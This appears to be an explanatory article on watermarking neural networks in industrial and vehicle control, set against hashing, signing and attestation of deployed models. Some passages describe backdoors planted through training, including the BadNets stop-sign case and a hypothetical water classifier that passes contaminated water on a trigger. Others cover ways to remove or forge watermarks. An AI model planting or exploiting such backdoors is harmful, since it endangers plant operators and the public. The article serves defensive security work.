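# Watermarking neural networks in cyber-physical systems to prove ownership and detect tampering

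## Neural networks in physical control, and what a watermark can show

A neural network watermark is a secret mark that a developer puts into a trained network's weights or behaviour so that someone with the key can detect it later. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) proposed the idea in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* as a way to protect the rights to models that companies share. Other researchers have since used watermarks to detect changes to a model. Both uses apply to cyber-physical systems, in which software reads sensors and controls physical equipment such as a vehicle, a robot, a power grid or a water plant.

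The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two definitions in its glossary entry *cyber physical systems*. One lists digital, analog, physical and human components, and the other describes systems whose behavior depends on both their computing and physical parts. People in industry more often use the term "operational technology", which in NIST's usage includes industrial control, building automation and transport systems, as well as equipment that only monitors or measures.

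### Where the networks sit

Some networks classify sensor data. Hoque, Riya and Sun (2023), in *Deep Learning model integrity checking mechanism using watermarking technique*, trained one to judge from readings such as hardness, conductivity and trihalomethanes (by-products of chlorination) whether water is fit to drink, and another to spot anomalies in meter readings from a 14-node test model of a power grid. Other networks interpret a scene, for example by recognising a stop sign in an image from a car's camera. A neural network controller issues the command itself. The controller in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) takes a camera image and a measurement of the robot's state, and outputs the pose the robot should move to next. Roboticists call a function from a robot's observations to its next action a policy.

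Published guidance suggests that plants mostly use neural networks to classify, predict and advise. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in the US and six other countries, sorts typical uses by layer of the plant. Close to the equipment, some modern programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers that control a machine or process line) run lightweight pre-trained models for load balancing, local anomaly detection or holding a known safe state. In the supervisory layers, operators use models to look for early signs of equipment failure and decide how to respond. Large language models typically stay in the business network. CISA also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate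 before operators notice them.

### One model from training to operation

Suppose a treatment plant buys the drinking-water classifier from a supplier that trains it, since, as Hoque and colleagues point out, good industrial data sets are expensive and often confidential. Anyone who can alter the training data or the training run can insert a backdoor, hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input carries a particular pattern. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) describes the well-known BadNets case, in which researchers added a small trigger to an image and a network then classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign with high confidence. A backdoored water classifier might classify contaminated water as drinkable whenever two readings matched a chosen pair of values, yet do well on every ordinary test. An inspector who compared the plant's copy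 with the supplier's original would find no difference, because the backdoor was there before anyone approved the model.

The plant then downloads the model file. Hoque and colleagues worry about devices that download a finished model and run it without checking its integrity. They give Tesla's Autopilot as an example of a model distributed by download, and they report that a full build involves 48 networks and takes 70,000 GPU hours. They cite no case of a model being swapped during download, so their argument is based on the missing check and not on recorded incidents. Still, an attacker who controlled the download server could substitute a different network with the same input and output format, and the plant's software would run it as usual.

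Anyone who can access the model file can also copy it. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) describes a simpler form of theft, in which a paying customer shares the model beyond the terms of the licence or sells it. An attacker may not need the file at all, and can instead send the model many queries and train an imitation on its outputs. *A survey of Deep Neural Network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) calls this a surrogate model attack.

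An engineer installing the model may have to shrink it to fit a weak processor. A common method is pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. The installed model then legitimately differs from the delivered one, so any check for an exact copy needs a new reference. If the operator instead rents the model from a cloud host, the plant's staff never see the weights, and Gao and colleagues include a malicious host among the parties who might alter them.

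Conditions can change after a model is trained. A new water source can make the old training data a poor guide, and CISA recommends that operators keep refining models with fresh plant data. Engineers can do this by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model. An intruder who retrains the model without permission uses the same procedure. Both alter the weights, and the new weights contain no record of who had permission.

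While the model runs, the device holds a working copy of the weights in memory, where a hardware fault or an attacker can flip a bit. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping just the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. The file on disk stays intact, so checking only the file won't reveal the change.

If someone feeds the approved classifier false sensor readings, it will pass bad water even though its weights are unchanged, so no watermark inside the model can reveal the attack.

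### Whose model is it, and is it still the approved one?

A supplier who finds a suspiciously similar product on the market may want to prove theft by showing that the model inside it is a copy of one the supplier owns. An operator wants to verify the integrity of the model in its own plant, meaning that nobody has changed or replaced it without authorisation. Threats to integrity include substitution, unauthorised retraining, backdoors added later and flipped bits.

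A watermark can serve either purpose because a large network has far more weights than its task needs. Many settings of the weights perform about equally well, so the developer can choose one that also encodes a mark. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the task for ownership marks as embedding a string of T bits, **b** ∈ {0,1}ᵀ, into the parameters of one or more layers. Such multi-bit schemes let the key holder read out a message, such as a customer number, while a zero-bit scheme only lets the key holder decide whether a known mark is present. In either case, the developer trades off what Li and colleagues call capacity (how much the mark can carry), robustness (how well it survives changes) and fidelity (how little it harms the model's performance).

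To prove ownership, the supplier needs a robust watermark, one that survives changes to the model. Li and colleagues call a mark robust if it survives ordinary processing such as fine-tuning and pruning, and secure if it also survives deliberate attempts to remove it, so that a thief can destroy it only by badly damaging the model. To detect tampering, the operator needs a fragile watermark, which breaks when the model changes. Fragile marks came later to neural networks. Gao and colleagues date the first work to 2019, and in their 2021 taxonomy Li and colleagues still listed network watermarks as "robust only". Many fragile schemes add nothing to the model and instead search for inputs on which its answers are unusually sensitive to changes in the model, but Gao and colleagues still classify them as fragile watermarks.

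A watermark that survives a certain change to a model cannot show whether that change took place. For example, an ownership mark that survives fine-tuning cannot warn an operator that someone has fine-tuned the model. A strictly fragile mark would break under fine-tuning, but it would also break under authorised updates. Hoque and colleagues instead propose an integrity check whose mark should survive further training, so that operators can keep updating the model. This check may well expose replacement of the whole model, but the better its mark survives training, the harder it is to detect an intruder's retraining.

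Engineers can also check integrity without a watermark. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A supplier can use a private key to compute a digital signature from the file, and anyone with the public key can check it. In attestation, trusted hardware signs a report of which software or model a device has loaded. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking resembles hashing, and they justify watermarks partly by cases where the person checking cannot access the model to hash it.

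### Access and error

The methods a checker can use depend on what they can access. In a white-box check they can read the model's weights, while in a black-box check they can only send inputs and read the outputs. Black-box checks often use a trigger set, a group of secret inputs for which the developer has trained the marked model to give chosen answers. An owner who suspects a competitor of copying a model can usually expect black-box access at best. A plant operator has the device itself, but the vendor may not give them access to the weights.

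Either check can go wrong in two ways, and the costs depend on the question.

| | Ownership test | Tamper test |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The test declares an unmarked model marked, and the owner accuses an innocent firm | The test declares an intact model changed, and operators stop a healthy process |
| Missed detection | The test finds no mark in a stolen copy, and the owner has no proof | The test passes a changed model, which goes on informing or controlling the plant |

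The false positive rate is the share of unmarked models that an ownership test wrongly declares marked, or the share of intact models that a tamper test wrongly declares changed. For ownership marks, Li and colleagues observe that a developer can fairly easily eliminate missed detections on an unmodified marked model, but can never guarantee zero false positives and has to estimate them statistically. If an unmarked model with *c* possible answers guessed at random on each of *n* triggers, it would match them all with probability *c*⁻ⁿ. With ten classes, six triggers reduce that probability to one in a million. With two classes, such as drinkable or not, the owner needs twenty triggers. Real models do not guess independently, so the owner also has to measure the rate on unmarked models.

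Tamper tests run so often that even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If 1,000 devices were each checked hourly with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, operators would face about 24 false alarms a day, in a plant where genuine tampering may never occur. CISA asks operators to weigh false positives against the base rate of true positives, and lists unnecessary downtime and distracted staff among the harms of bad alarms.

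### What changes when the output moves something

Most of the evidence on model watermarks comes from networks that classify images, so it can't be assumed to hold for networks that control physical systems. Li and colleagues noted this focus on image classification in 2021. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found the same focus in research on fragile watermarks and called for work on text, audio and video, but didn't mention control.

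A classifier's answer to a trigger either matches the chosen label or does not, but a controller outputs continuous values, such as a target position, so the checker has to decide how close counts as a match. If the tolerance is too wide, unmarked models pass, and if it is too narrow, the marked model may fail because a different processor rounds differently. The inputs differ too. Hoque and colleagues object that many schemes rely on the fixed range of pixel values, 0 to 255 in each colour channel, while industrial sensors produce values with no common range or distribution. They rescale every reading to lie between 0 and 1, but they tested this only on classifiers and leave networks that predict a quantity to future work.

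CISA cautions that AI systems may miss the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment, and that this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control. A watermark check that shares the controller's processor uses processing time the controller needs. Plants also keep devices running for years, and CISA says many plants depend on older equipment with limited computing power. A watermark key therefore has to stay secret for years, and the check has to run on the existing hardware.

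Testing for a watermark can also disturb the plant, because a live controller responds to a trigger input with a command that may move a valve or an arm, whereas an image classifier would at worst return a strange label. Engineers can disconnect the controller's output first, but that takes it out of service. They can query a copy instead, but that doesn't show what is in the running device's memory. CISA recommends testing on dedicated infrastructure and then on realistic non-production systems before anything reaches the live plant. This is sound advice before installation, but it does little for a check that has to be repeated every hour afterwards. Outside checkers face a further obstacle because CISA prefers arrangements in which data leaves the plant network and nobody has a standing connection into it.

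### Two things called watermarking

In control engineering, dynamic watermarking means adding a small secret random signal to the command on its way to the equipment, not marking the model. If the network asks for *u* at time *t*, the equipment receives *u* + *φ*, where only the defender knows *φ*. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* explains that genuine images from a camera-guided robot will show the robot's physical response to *φ*. An attacker who supplies old or invented images does not know *φ* and so cannot easily reproduce that response.

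Adding a signal to the control command can reveal false sensor data, which no mark in the network's weights can do. But the signal is added after the network outputs the command, so a stolen copy of the network contains no trace of it, and replacing the network may not trigger the alarm if the sensor data is genuine.

Li and colleagues also use the term "dynamic watermarking", but for a mark that the key holder reads from a model's response to chosen inputs. Both senses differ from the watermarks that AI companies put into generated text and images. A company hides a statistical pattern in the word choices or pixels, and someone with the key can later establish that the content came from its system. This check examines the content, which may have spread far from the model that produced it, and finding the pattern does not establish that the model's weights are still the ones somebody approved.

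## Ownership marks in the weights and in trigger answers

Later ownership marks follow two designs from 2017 and 2018. In one, the owner stores a message in the weights and needs the suspect's model file to read it. In the other, the owner trains the model to give wrong answers to secret inputs, and only has to query the suspect's model to check for them. Their inventors tested both designs on image classifiers.

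### A message in the weights

Uchida and colleagues put their mark in one convolutional layer, a layer of many small filters that slide across an image. A developer can reorder the filters without changing the network's output, as long as they reorder the next layer to match. The scheme therefore averages over the filters first, which leaves a list of numbers **w**. The owner also draws a secret table of random numbers **X**, with one row per bit of the message. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies each number in **w** by the corresponding number in row *j*, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

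*b*ⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

In an unmarked network the signs are random, so about half the bits will be wrong. To write a message, the developer adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

*E*(**w**) = *E*₀(**w**) + λ*E*ᴿ(**w**)

*E*₀ is the loss on the network's real task, and *E*ᴿ is a penalty (binary cross-entropy) that grows when the sums have the wrong sign. The constant λ controls how strongly the penalty counts, and Uchida and colleagues set it to 0.01. Training keeps the table **X** fixed and adjusts the network's weights until the signs of the sums encode the message. All the bits share the same weights, but Li and colleagues explain that the owner can still separate them because the random rows of **X** are statistically orthogonal (nearly at right angles to one another).

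Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into a layer with 576 averaged weights, in a network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The marked network misclassified 7.97 per cent of test images, against 8.04 per cent for an unmarked one. They also tried storing each bit in a single weight, or in the difference between two weights. Both variants raised the error slightly and visibly changed the distribution of the weights, which could reveal the mark. Writing the message into a finished network, without training on the real task at the same time, had raised the error to 10.57 per cent by the time every bit was readable.

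The mark survived fine-tuning with no wrong bits, even when the fine-tuning used a different image collection from the original training. It also survived the removal of the smallest 65 per cent of the layer's weights, and when 80 per cent were removed, only two of the 256 bits were wrong.

It did less well against overwriting, in which someone adds a second mark to the same layer. In preliminary tests, this flipped 30.9 per cent of the original bits in the smallest of three layers, 8.6 per cent in the next and 0.4 per cent in the largest. Even in the smallest layer, about 177 of the owner's 256 bits would still match, compared with 128, give or take 8, in an unrelated network. That is enough to show that the mark was once there, but a customer number stored in it would be unreadable without heavy error correction.

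### Wrong answers on purpose

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* uses a backdoor as the mark. The experimenters assigned random classes to 100 abstract images, called triggers. They then trained the network as usual, except that they added two triggers to each batch of training images. On CIFAR-10, the marked network gave the assigned class for all 100 triggers and classified 93.81 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. An unmarked network classified 93.42 per cent of the test images correctly and matched 7 of the triggers, close to the 10 expected by chance.

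Anyone who buys such a model also gets its planted errors. These may be harmless in a camera system, which is unlikely to see those abstract pictures. But a network that reads only a few sensor values has far fewer possible inputs, so a trigger could lie close to readings that the plant produces.

To prevent anyone from inventing a trigger set after seeing a model, the owner has to publish a commitment to every image and label beforehand, for example on a blockchain. A commitment is a cryptographic value that hides its content but prevents the owner from changing it later. In a dispute the owner reveals the images and labels to a judge, who makes three checks:

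- The labels are wrong for those images, since any good model would give the right ones.
- The images and labels match the published commitments.
- The suspect model gives nearly all of the chosen answers.

Anyone who learns the triggers can train them out of a model, so the owner has to trust the judge to keep them secret. An owner who expects several disputes can plant several trigger sets and reveal one at a time, although too many sets would reduce the model's accuracy. The paper sketches a protocol that would prove ownership without revealing the triggers, but leaves an efficient version to future work.

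The experimenters then fine-tuned the marked models with as much data and for as many passes as the original training. Models that had learned the triggers from the start kept nearly all of them, but those that had learned them after ordinary training lost far more when they had their output layer reset and everything retrained. A second trigger set, planted in an already marked model, also faded under retraining while the original remained, so retraining might help show whose mark came first.

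Results were weaker when the model moved to a new task. After retraining on a different image collection, the two CIFAR models still gave 72 and 62 of the 100 chosen answers, and a model that went from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to CIFAR-10 gave 24. Chance cannot explain these scores, but the experimenters had to restore the network's original output layer to get them, because the new task had different classes. An owner who can only query a competitor's product can't do that, so checking this black-box mark after a change of task requires white-box access.

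### Marks in the activations

*DeepSigns* (Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) proposed marking a network's activations, the intermediate values that its layers compute for a particular input, instead of its weights. A fuller version followed in 2019.

In a trained classifier, the activations for inputs of one class tend to cluster around a centre. The owner picks one or more classes and trains the network with two extra loss terms. One tightens the chosen clusters and pushes their centres away from the others. The other embeds the mark as Uchida's penalty does, but the secret table multiplies a cluster's centre instead of the weights. Reading the mark requires access to the inside of the model. The owner feeds in a sample of training data from the chosen classes (the experiments used 1 per cent of the training set), averages the activations, multiplies the result by the table and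 reads off the bits.

For black-box cases, DeepSigns adds a trigger set and chooses its inputs more carefully than *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* does. The owner generates random inputs and keeps those whose activations fall in regions that hardly any training data reach, so that the planted answers interfere less with the real task. The owner starts with twenty times as many candidates as needed and, after fine-tuning, discards any that the marked model gets wrong or that the original model already answered as planned.

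Darvish Rouhani and colleagues tested both kinds of mark on classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and also tested the trigger set on ImageNet. Fine-tuning removed none of the marks, even after 200 passes through the training data for digits and CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet.

The two versions give different limits for pruning. In 2018 Darvish Rouhani and colleagues reported that the trigger answers tolerated the removal of up to 60 per cent of the weights in the digits network but only 35 per cent in the CIFAR-10 network, while the marks in the activations tolerated 90 and 99 per cent respectively. The 2019 version gives 90 per cent for the digits and 99 per cent for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and doesn't list separate, lower limits for trigger answers. An engineer who plans to prune a model before installing it should probably allow for the 2018 figures.

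In the overwriting test, the attacker added a second mark, knowing which layer held the owner's mark but not the owner's key. The marks in the activations survived with no wrong bits, but the digit and CIFAR-10 models got an average of 8 or 9 of the owner's 20 triggers wrong, and the ImageNet model got between 10 and 11 wrong. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues still counted all of these as successful detections, which raises the question of how many matches are enough.

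### How often would an unrelated model pass?

Suppose the owner has *K* triggers and draws a label for each at random from *C* classes. An unrelated model answers class *j* with some probability *p*ⱼ. Whatever it answers, the owner's label agrees with probability 1/*C*, because

Σⱼ *p*ⱼ × 1/*C* = 1/*C*.

This is true even if the model strongly favours one class. Since the owner drew each label separately, the matches are also independent of one another, and their number follows a binomial distribution:

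P(at least *m* matches) = Σₖ₌ₘᴷ (*K* choose *k*) (1/*C*)ᵏ (1 − 1/*C*)ᴷ⁻ᵏ

With 20 triggers and ten classes, an unrelated model gets 10 or more triggers right about 7 times in a million. There are 184,756 ways to match exactly 10, each with probability 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, which gives 6.4 in a million. Scores of 11 or more add another 0.7 in a million.

DeepSigns has a looser threshold. With 20 triggers and ten classes, it accepts any model with at least 8 matches, which an unrelated model would reach about 4 times in 10,000. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 2 matches out of 20 give similar confidence. But for a water classifier that answers only "drinkable" or "not drinkable", 10 matches out of 20 are no evidence of ownership, since an unrelated model would get at least that many 59 per cent of the time.

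The calculation assumes, among other things, that the labels are random. If the owner chose them by hand and gave every trigger the same class, a model biased towards that class could match them all. DeepSigns makes the labels slightly less random by discarding triggers that the original model already answered as planned. In the worst case, this raises the chance of matching a trigger from one in ten to one in nine and the calculated result from 7 in a million to about 18 in a million, which hardly matters.

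The number of products tested matters more. An owner who tested 10,000 unrelated products at the DeepSigns threshold should expect about four false accusations. Requiring 10 matches would reduce the expected number to 0.07.

Only a very large number of measurements on real models could replace the calculation. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues queried six unmarked models and found no false positives, but at 95 per cent confidence that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 39 per cent.

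### Commands instead of classes

A controller outputs a number instead of a class, so the owner counts an answer as a match if it is close enough to the target. Suppose a network outputs a steering angle between −30° and 30°, and the owner accepts any answer within 3° of the target. If the owner draws each target at random from the whole range, an unrelated network will match with a probability of at most 6/60, or one in ten, so the numbers for ten classes apply here too.

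But random targets include sharp turns, and few manufacturers would want to train a vehicle to turn sharply in response to a secret input. A cautious owner might keep all the targets within 6° of straight ahead. The same tolerance would then cover up to half of that range, so 10 matches out of 20 would again be worthless as evidence. A narrower tolerance would make chance matches less likely, but the owner would be more likely to miss a stolen copy.

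The problem is easier when the network has several outputs. If the owner draws a separate target for each of a robot arm's six joints, an unrelated network might have a one in ten chance of matching each target. Its chance of matching all six on a single trigger would then be one in a million. The owner still has to find commands that are unusual enough to count as evidence and safe enough to carry out. DeepSigns does not address this, because its trigger set is for classifiers. Some designers of robot watermarks instead look for a pattern in the robot's movement over time.

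### Forged claims

These probabilities assume that the claimant fixed the key before seeing the suspect model, but Uchida and colleagues' scheme does not enforce this. Their layer has 576 averaged weights and the message has 256 bits, so for any set of weights, a great many tables **X** produce any chosen message. A false claimant who has the weights can find such a table without changing the model and get a perfect match. A perfect match is therefore evidence of ownership only if the claimant can show that the table existed before the dispute.

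The published commitments in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* are one answer. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) offers another, called NeuralMark. It keeps Uchida's extra loss term and read-out by sign, but the owner computes the message as a 256-bit hash of the secret table rather than choosing it. Changing the table even slightly produces a completely different message, so a forger can't adjust the table to fit a message.

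The hash also determines which weights carry the mark. The owner lines up its 256 bits with the layer's weights, repeating the bits as needed, and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. After four rounds, about one weight in sixteen remains. The owner averages the remaining weights in groups and writes the message into the averages. An attacker with a different key will select mostly different weights, so the attacker's mark should do little damage to the owner's.

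A claim passes verification only if the claimant's message is the hash of their table and at least 88.28 per cent of the bits (226 of 256) match. Yao and colleagues put the chance of a forged key reaching this threshold below 2⁻¹²⁸. Their formula gives about 2⁻¹²⁶, but the difference has no practical importance.

They compared NeuralMark with Uchida's scheme and two more recent ones, which they call GreedyMark and VoteMark. GreedyMark writes the mark into the most important weights and has no separate secret key. VoteMark adds noise to the marked weights and takes a majority vote over several readings. The table gives the percentage of bits that matched in three of their tests. In the forgery row, a low figure is good, and about 50 per cent is what chance would produce. The other rows show how much of the owner's original mark matched, so higher is better.

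| Test by Yao and colleagues | Uchida's scheme | GreedyMark | VoteMark | NeuralMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged claim on an unchanged CIFAR-10 model | 100 | 50.70 | 100 | 48.56 |
| Overwriting with the strongest second mark | 53.90 | 49.60 | 59.37 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning from CIFAR-10 to the 100-class CIFAR-100 (AlexNet) | 92.18 | 98.82 | 96.09 | 100 |

The overwriting result is the most impressive, because the original mark survived intact even though the second mark had a thousand times its weight in training. The original mark can still be removed, though. When Yao and colleagues raised the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, to 0.1 in the move from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, only 60.54 per cent of NeuralMark's bits still matched. The model's accuracy also fell to about 52 per cent, compared with about 72 per cent for an unmarked model after ordinary fine-tuning.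 Yao and colleagues count this as a failed attack because the model was ruined, but it would be a success for a thief willing to accept a much worse model.

NeuralMark's forgery result is less informative than it looks because Yao and colleagues tried only ten random marks, and random marks match about half the bits by definition. The protection against forgery comes from the hash function, which cryptographers have studied for years.

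A thief could still generate a valid key and add a second mark to the stolen model, so that both parties pass verification. Yao and colleagues reply that only the owner can produce a copy that contains their own mark but not the other party's. This argument is reasonable as long as the original mark survives and the owner has kept such a copy. A dated commitment to the key would settle the question more directly, and an owner could easily combine it with NeuralMark.

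Networks marked with NeuralMark lost little accuracy in most of Yao and colleagues' tests, which covered 13 network designs, including two small language models. The largest loss among the image classifiers was about 1.3 percentage points. None of the networks was a controller. NeuralMark also needs access to the weights, and Yao and colleagues leave black-box marks to future work.

Uchida's scheme, as published in 2017, is no longer adequate for a dispute with a capable opponent, although NeuralMark still uses its loss term and read-out. Trigger sets remain the obvious choice for an owner who can only send queries, provided the suspect model still performs the same task. A thief who trains an imitation on the original model's outputs starts with fresh weights, so a mark in the original's weights would not carry over.

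### A common test

Most of these results come from inventors who tested their own schemes and chose their own attacks. MPAI, a standards body whose full name is Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence, has drawn up a common procedure. Its requirements text, which it circulated for comment, gives the choice of networks and messages to an independent tester. The tester sends the inventor a set of unmarked networks and messages, and the inventor returns a marked copy for each combination. The tester then measures four things:

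- how much the mark changes the network's performance on its task
- how often the detector raises a false alarm or misses a mark
- what share of the message the decoder gets wrong
- how much time and computing power it takes to insert and read the mark.

The tester repeats the detection and decoding tests after modifying the networks. The text's examples include removing the smallest 5 to 60 per cent of the weights, fine-tuning for up to half the original training time, storing the weights with as few as 2 bits each, and adding two to four further marks. This procedure would have revealed that Uchida's scheme is vulnerable to overwriting. It would not have detected the forged keys, because none of the listed modifications involves a claimant inventing a key for an unchanged model.

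MPAI calculates its false alarm figure by dividing the number of false alarms by all the networks in the test, marked and unmarked. This makes the figure lower than the false positive rate, which divides by the unmarked networks only. With nine messages per network, only a tenth of the networks are unmarked, so a detector that flagged every network as marked would have a false alarm figure of 10 per cent and a false positive rate of 100 per cent.

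The performance test can also miss harm to a controller, because it compares outputs on a fixed test data set, while a controller's outputs affect its next inputs. A small change in each command might look harmless on recorded data and still make a vehicle drift or a robot arm oscillate, so a tester would also have to run the marked controller in a simulator.

### What a court would need

A suspected theft of a vehicle's or robot's neural network might end up in court, where the owner would have to explain the watermark evidence to a judge. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* assumes the judge will run the verification and keep the triggers secret, but it gives no example of a court that has done so.

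Even a perfect match would only show that the suspect model descends from the marked one. A paying customer's copy would match just as well, so the owner also has to show that the accused had no right to it. Marks that carry a message can help, and Uchida and colleagues suggest giving each recipient an individually marked copy. If a copy turned up at a competitor, the message would identify the customer who received it, but it wouldn't show whether that customer sold the copy or lost it to an intruder. To check a mark in the weights, the owner would first have to get those weights from the accused firm, whereas with a trigger set the owner could buy the product and test it before filing a claim.

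## Signing, hashing and attesting a deployed model

A plant operator or vehicle manufacturer checking its own equipment has an easier task than an owner trying to prove theft, because it knows which model it approved and can keep an exact copy. Software engineers have long used hashes and digital signatures to check programs against an approved copy, and the same tools work on model files. An integrity watermark is therefore worth adding only if it detects something a signature check would miss, or works where nobody can check a signature.

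### From the supplier's file to the running model

Suppose the supplier of the drinking-water classifier wants the plant to run exactly the files it delivered. The supplier first runs them through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. Flipping a single bit of one weight changes about half of the 256 output bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

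The supplier should hash the weights, the ranges that the software uses to rescale each sensor reading, and the list that links output numbers to labels. The classifier depends on all three. An intruder who swaps two labels can make the software report contaminated water as drinkable without changing the weights.

A hash stored next to the model offers little protection, since an intruder who can replace the model can also replace the hash. The supplier therefore signs the hashes. The plant holds only the public key, so an intruder who breaks into the plant cannot forge a signature. Most watermark checks lack this advantage, because whoever runs them must hold the secret the mark depends on.

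At installation, the device recomputes the hashes, compares them with the signed ones and checks the signature. It repeats this at every start-up, in case someone has altered the stored file. The loader should hash the same bytes it puts into memory. If it hashes the file and then reads it again to load it, an intruder could swap the file in between. The loader also has to be trustworthy, so engineers build a chain in which code in permanent memory checks the first program, which checks the next, until the loader checks the model.

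Engineers also have to decide what happens when the signature check fails. Blocking the controller from starting could leave a valve uncontrolled. CISA recommends failsafe mechanisms that return an AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and a failed check is a good reason to use them.

So far the device has only checked itself. For attestation, it also needs a trusted chip with its own private key. As the device starts, each program records in the chip the hash of the next program, and the loader records the hash of the model. In the usual exchange, described by Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2021) in *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions*, a verifier then sends the device a challenge, and the device returns a signature over the challenge and the hash. If the challenge is a fresh random number, an intruder can't replay an old answer.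 The operator's server then compares the reported hash with the one the supplier signed.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has produced a standard tool for hashing and signing models. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of each of the model's files. Signing the manifest therefore protects label lists and settings as well as weights, as long as they are in the model's folder.

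Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first stable version of Model Signing on 4 April 2025, which accepts models of any format and size. Signers can use an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login such as a Google or GitHub account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a user checks a model by naming the identity that should have signed it and the provider that vouches for that identity. A key pair may be simpler for an isolated plant.

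A specification followed in June 2025. Maruseac (2025) thanked contributors at Google, HiddenLayer, NVIDIA, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft. By May 2026, a package mirror at CERN listed *model-signing 1.1.1*.

The best-documented adopters are catalogues from which developers download models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that it has also integrated the specification into Google's Kaggle, but HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, says only that both catalogues are "actively adopting" it. Signing models in a catalogue addresses Hoque and colleagues' concern about unchecked downloads, but it doesn't show that any plant or vehicle checks the signature again at start-up.

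Google (2025) says signatures let users verify that an application uses exactly the model its developers created. That is true only if the application loads the files the user verified. The verification tool checks a folder, so the device's start-up software has to ensure that the running model comes from that folder.

### Does hashing cost too much?

Hoque and colleagues call hashing infeasible for models that keep changing, because the operator would have to recompute the hash after each update. The time this takes can be estimated from the SHA-256 algorithm, which processes data in 64-byte blocks and performs 64 rounds on each block, or one round per byte. A round takes roughly 35 simple operations, so an estimate of 50 processor cycles per byte leaves room for memory access. At that rate, a 100 MHz microcontroller would hash about 2 MB a second. The table also includes a 1 GHz processor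 that takes the same number of cycles per byte, and a faster one with built-in SHA-256 instructions and an assumed speed of 500 MB a second. All three speeds are estimates.

| Processor | Estimated speed | 1 MB model | 10 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz microcontroller | 2 MB/s | 0.5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| 1 GHz processor, ordinary instructions | 20 MB/s | 0.05 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Processor with SHA-256 instructions | 500 MB/s | 0.002 seconds | 20 seconds |

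The 83 minutes is hypothetical, since a microcontroller of that kind could not run a 10 GB model. The 8 minutes of hashing need not delay an update, because the device can hash the data as it arrives, and downloading 10 GB at 100 megabits a second takes over 13 minutes.

Retraining a network takes far more computation than hashing it. In a small network where each weight takes part in one multiplication per example, training on an example takes about three operations per weight, one to compute the answer and two to work out the corrections. Hashing a 32-bit weight takes about 200 operations. Hashing the network therefore takes about as much computation as training it on 67 examples. One training pass through 3,000 sensor readings takes 45 times as much computation as hashing.

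The gap is wider for image networks, which use each weight many times per image. *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) presents a scheme for controlling which models a device may run. Its smallest network takes up 1.3 MB and needs 24 million multiply-add operations to classify a handwritten digit. Hashing that network takes about 65 million operations, while one training pass through the standard 60,000 digits takes about 4.3 trillion, or 66,000 times as many. The difference in time is smaller, because training hardware does many operations in parallel and hashing mostly proceeds step by step. But even if training ran a thousand times as many operations per second as hashing, the pass would still take 66 times as long as the hash.

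The claim of infeasibility is therefore wrong for ordinary updates. A stronger objection is that a vehicle with a very large model might have to wait 20 seconds at start-up before it can drive. Another is that some models adjust their weights continuously while they work. A signature is meaningful only if someone has first decided that the new version is acceptable, and nobody can do that every second.

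### A signed record of versions

For retraining in separate steps, the operator can keep a signed list of approved versions. Each entry contains a version number, the hash of the new model, the hash of the previous entry, and the name of whoever approved the change:

entryₙ = (*n*, hash(modelₙ), hash(entryₙ₋₁), approval)

Suppose the supplier signs version 1 of the water classifier. After the plant connects a new water source, an engineer fine-tunes the model, tests it and signs version 2. The device accepts version 2 because it trusts the engineer's key. If an intruder fine-tunes the model with the same software, the new weights may look just as plausible, but the device rejects them because they have no signed entry.

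Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so deleting or altering an old entry breaks the chain. The device should also store the highest version number it has accepted and reject anything lower. Otherwise an intruder could reinstall version 1, which still has a valid signature but may be inaccurate on the new water source. If version 2 turns out to be faulty, the engineer can approve the old weights again as version 3.

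### What official guidance and rules ask for

*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, already requires vehicle manufacturers to keep a similar record. It covers cars, goods vehicles and several other categories if they permit software updates. It defines software as digital data and instructions in an electronic control system, which is broad enough to include a network's weights.

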